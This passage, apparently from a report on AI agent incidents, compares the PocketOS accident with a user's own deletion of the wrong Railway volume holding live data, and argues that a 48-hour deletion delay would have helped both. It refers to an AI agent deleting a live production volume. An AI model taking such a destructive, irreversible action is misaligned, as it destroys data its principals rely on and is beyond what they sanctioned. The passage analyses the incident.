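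The reports also don't compare agents with people doing the same work. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for help after using the same API request to delete the wrong volume, which contained live data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. That was the only staff reply, while the PocketOS case became international news. Without knowing how many such requests people and agents make, nobody can tell from these two cases whether people or agents are more likely to delete the wrong volume. A 48-hour delay would have given both customers time to cancel the deletion.
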